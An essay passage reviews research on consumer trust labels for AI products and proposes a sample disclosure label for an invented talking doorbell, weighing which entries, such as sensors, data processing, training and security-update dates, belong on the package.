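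*The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) bases its AI labels on the washing instructions in clothes. The labels are for people who don't want to study how a model works, and automated tests check whether the model keeps its stated guarantees. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), which involved one of the same researchers, tested graded labels for two image recognition models on 16 people, all but one of whom had practical experience with AI. The participants liked the simplicity, and one said it was like shopping for a washing machine. However, the researchers recruited them through their own networks, and ordinary shoppers, who usually know less about AI, may react differently.

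*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) examined how the general public responds to an existing Swiss seal, the Digital Trust Label, which condenses 35 criteria into four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. In a survey, 302 Swiss adults rated how much they would trust AI in situations such as medical diagnosis and choosing music, first without the seal and then with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

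Some of that increase may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find, since the same people answered twice and no comparison group did so without a seal. The accompanying interviews with 12 people are more useful for designing a label. Eleven of them correctly expected what "security" would cover, but only two did so for "fair user interaction", which includes matters such as equal treatment and price discrimination. The seal also doesn't show how often the AI is right. Some interviewees wanted to know this and feared that leaving it out could encourage "blind trust".

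Pfeuffer asked a hundred German-speaking adults to rate fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which had a traffic-light label showing how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Green labels increased people's trust in a product and their intention to use it, and red labels reduced both. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. Pfeuffer concluded that AI labels should be compulsory and have several levels, because people otherwise assume that an unknown product is average.

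The experiment also shows a danger in such labels. Pfeuffer assigned the colours to products at random and deliberately set no rules for earning green. Participants knew the seven criteria but not how they combined into a colour, yet the colour strongly affected their ratings. A label can therefore change people's minds without telling them anything specific about a product, which gives makers a strong reason to lobby for lenient thresholds.

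A label on a household device is more useful if it states plain facts than if it grades trustworthiness. Buyers disagree about whether they want a doorbell that recognises faces, so a single grade can't suit them all. Grades would make more sense for something nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy, once regulators agree on how to test it.

### A label for a talking doorbell

**The label below is an illustration for an invented product.** It assumes that the maker runs its own AI models.

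| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Recognise faces (off until you turn it on); talk to visitors; describe video clips (with subscription) |
| Sensors | Camera, microphone, motion detector |
| Where it processes data | Faces: in the doorbell. Speech and descriptions: on our servers |
| Training | We do not train AI on recordings of you or your visitors |
| Without AI or internet | AI off: bell, live video and recording work. Internet off: only the bell works |
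| Security updates | Until at least 30 June 2032 |
| Later changes | We will ask before an update adds an AI function or sends new data to our servers |

The next table gives the case for each entry. The evidence comes mainly from the two Carnegie Mellon studies.

| Entry | Who would use it | Who could check it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Buyers who want or dislike a function; visitors, if the doorbell displays it | Reviewers; a laboratory | Indirect: inferences about people affect willingness to buy |
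| Sensors | Buyers and the people they live with | A laboratory that opens the device | Experts chose it for the package, and all 15 consumers understood it |
| Where it processes data | Buyers worried about leaks or snooping | A laboratory that monitors network traffic | Most of the 15 consumers could compare device and cloud storage |
| Training | Buyers who object to it; privacy regulators | An auditor with access to company records | Indirect: few people found "improve services" reassuring |
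| Without AI or internet | People with poor connections, or who don't want the AI | Any owner, by switching them off | Expert opinion |
| Security updates | Most buyers, including second-hand ones | Owners and regulators, as time passes | Strong effects in several choice experiments |
| Later changes | People who already own the doorbell | Owners and reviewers who compare versions | 11 of 128 people feared unwanted changes disguised as security updates |

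The entry on functions lists what the AI *can* do because settings and subscriptions differ between homes. A label based on the factory settings would leave out face recognition, even though many owners will turn it on. The entry uses specific verbs because "fair user interaction" failed for being too vague. "Smart visitor management" would have the same problem, since it could mean anything from a louder bell to a database of neighbours' faces.

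A complete list of sensors would be too long for some products. Jakkamsetti and colleagues list "cliff" and dirt sensors for a Roomba vacuum cleaner, but buyers don't need a label to tell them that it can detect the edge of a staircase. The entry could cover only sensors that can record or track people, such as cameras, microphones, radar, location sensors and the heart rate monitor in a fitness tracker.

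The label should say "on our servers" only if that is literally true. If the maker rented its language model, another company would receive visitors' speech, and the label should name that company or at least disclose that there is one. The training entry mentions visitors because readers might take "your recordings" to mean only the owner's voice.

The support date has the strongest evidence and is the easiest entry to introduce. Morgner and colleagues wanted a security label that buyers could understand and compare, and that didn't require outside testing before a product went on sale. A promised date meets all three conditions, because the maker can give it without measuring anything. They proposed entitling buyers to compensation if the maker failed to provide a promised update. They also wanted the date on both the device and the package, which would help someone buying a used doorbell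 without its box.

The last entry is the least tested and the hardest to write. "Updates may change features" is true of every connected device, so it carries almost no information. A promise to ask first gives the owner some control, but it needs an exception for urgent security fixes. The entry should also state what happens if the owner says no, and the linked page could explain that the doorbell keeps its old functions and still gets security updates.

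The linked page could also report how often the face recognition makes mistakes, as participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study wanted. An error rate has to be given with its test conditions, and the package has no room for them.

### The case for fewer entries

The doorbell's label has 98 words. At four words a second, a shopper would need about 25 seconds to read it, and more than a minute and a half to compare four doorbells. Many people won't spend that long on a label when they also want to know the price and whether the doorbell fits their door.

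People tend to ask for more information than they use. All 15 consumers in the Carnegie Mellon interviews wanted the technical details, even the ones they didn't understand, so they could be as informed as possible. But participants in Caven and colleagues' study came to prefer simpler labels once they had to use labels to compare products.

The evidence is stronger for some of the seven entries than for others. Security updates clearly belong on the package. The entries on training, offline use and later changes rest on expert opinion, indirect findings or past scandals. In the survey, facts about sharing, selling and keeping data most affected willingness to buy, but the doorbell's label omits them because they aren't specifically about AI. A separate AI label could distract shoppers from those facts. A general privacy and security label with a line or two about AI would be better.

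A shorter package label for the same doorbell might read:

> This device has a camera and a microphone, and its AI can recognise faces and talk to visitors. It sends sound and video to our servers. We do not sell or share the sound or video. The device will get security updates until at least 30 June 2032.

The short label takes about eight seconds to read, but a shopper who doesn't scan the code won't learn that face recognition runs in the doorbell, or that the maker doesn't train AI on the recordings. This makes the label inadequate for someone who cares mainly about training.

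Makers should not choose which facts go on the package. Two of the 15 consumers worried that companies would put important information only on the web page, and a maker that trains AI on customers' recordings would have a reason to do so. A regulator could fix the order of entries for each type of product and require the training entry on the package whenever a maker does such training. Makers with nothing alarming to report would then have the shortest labels.

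The full set of entries could still help people who never read it. Emami-Naeini and colleagues envisaged a version of the label that software can read and compare. An online shop could use it to let customers search for doorbells that recognise faces without a server, or ones that don't recognise faces at all.
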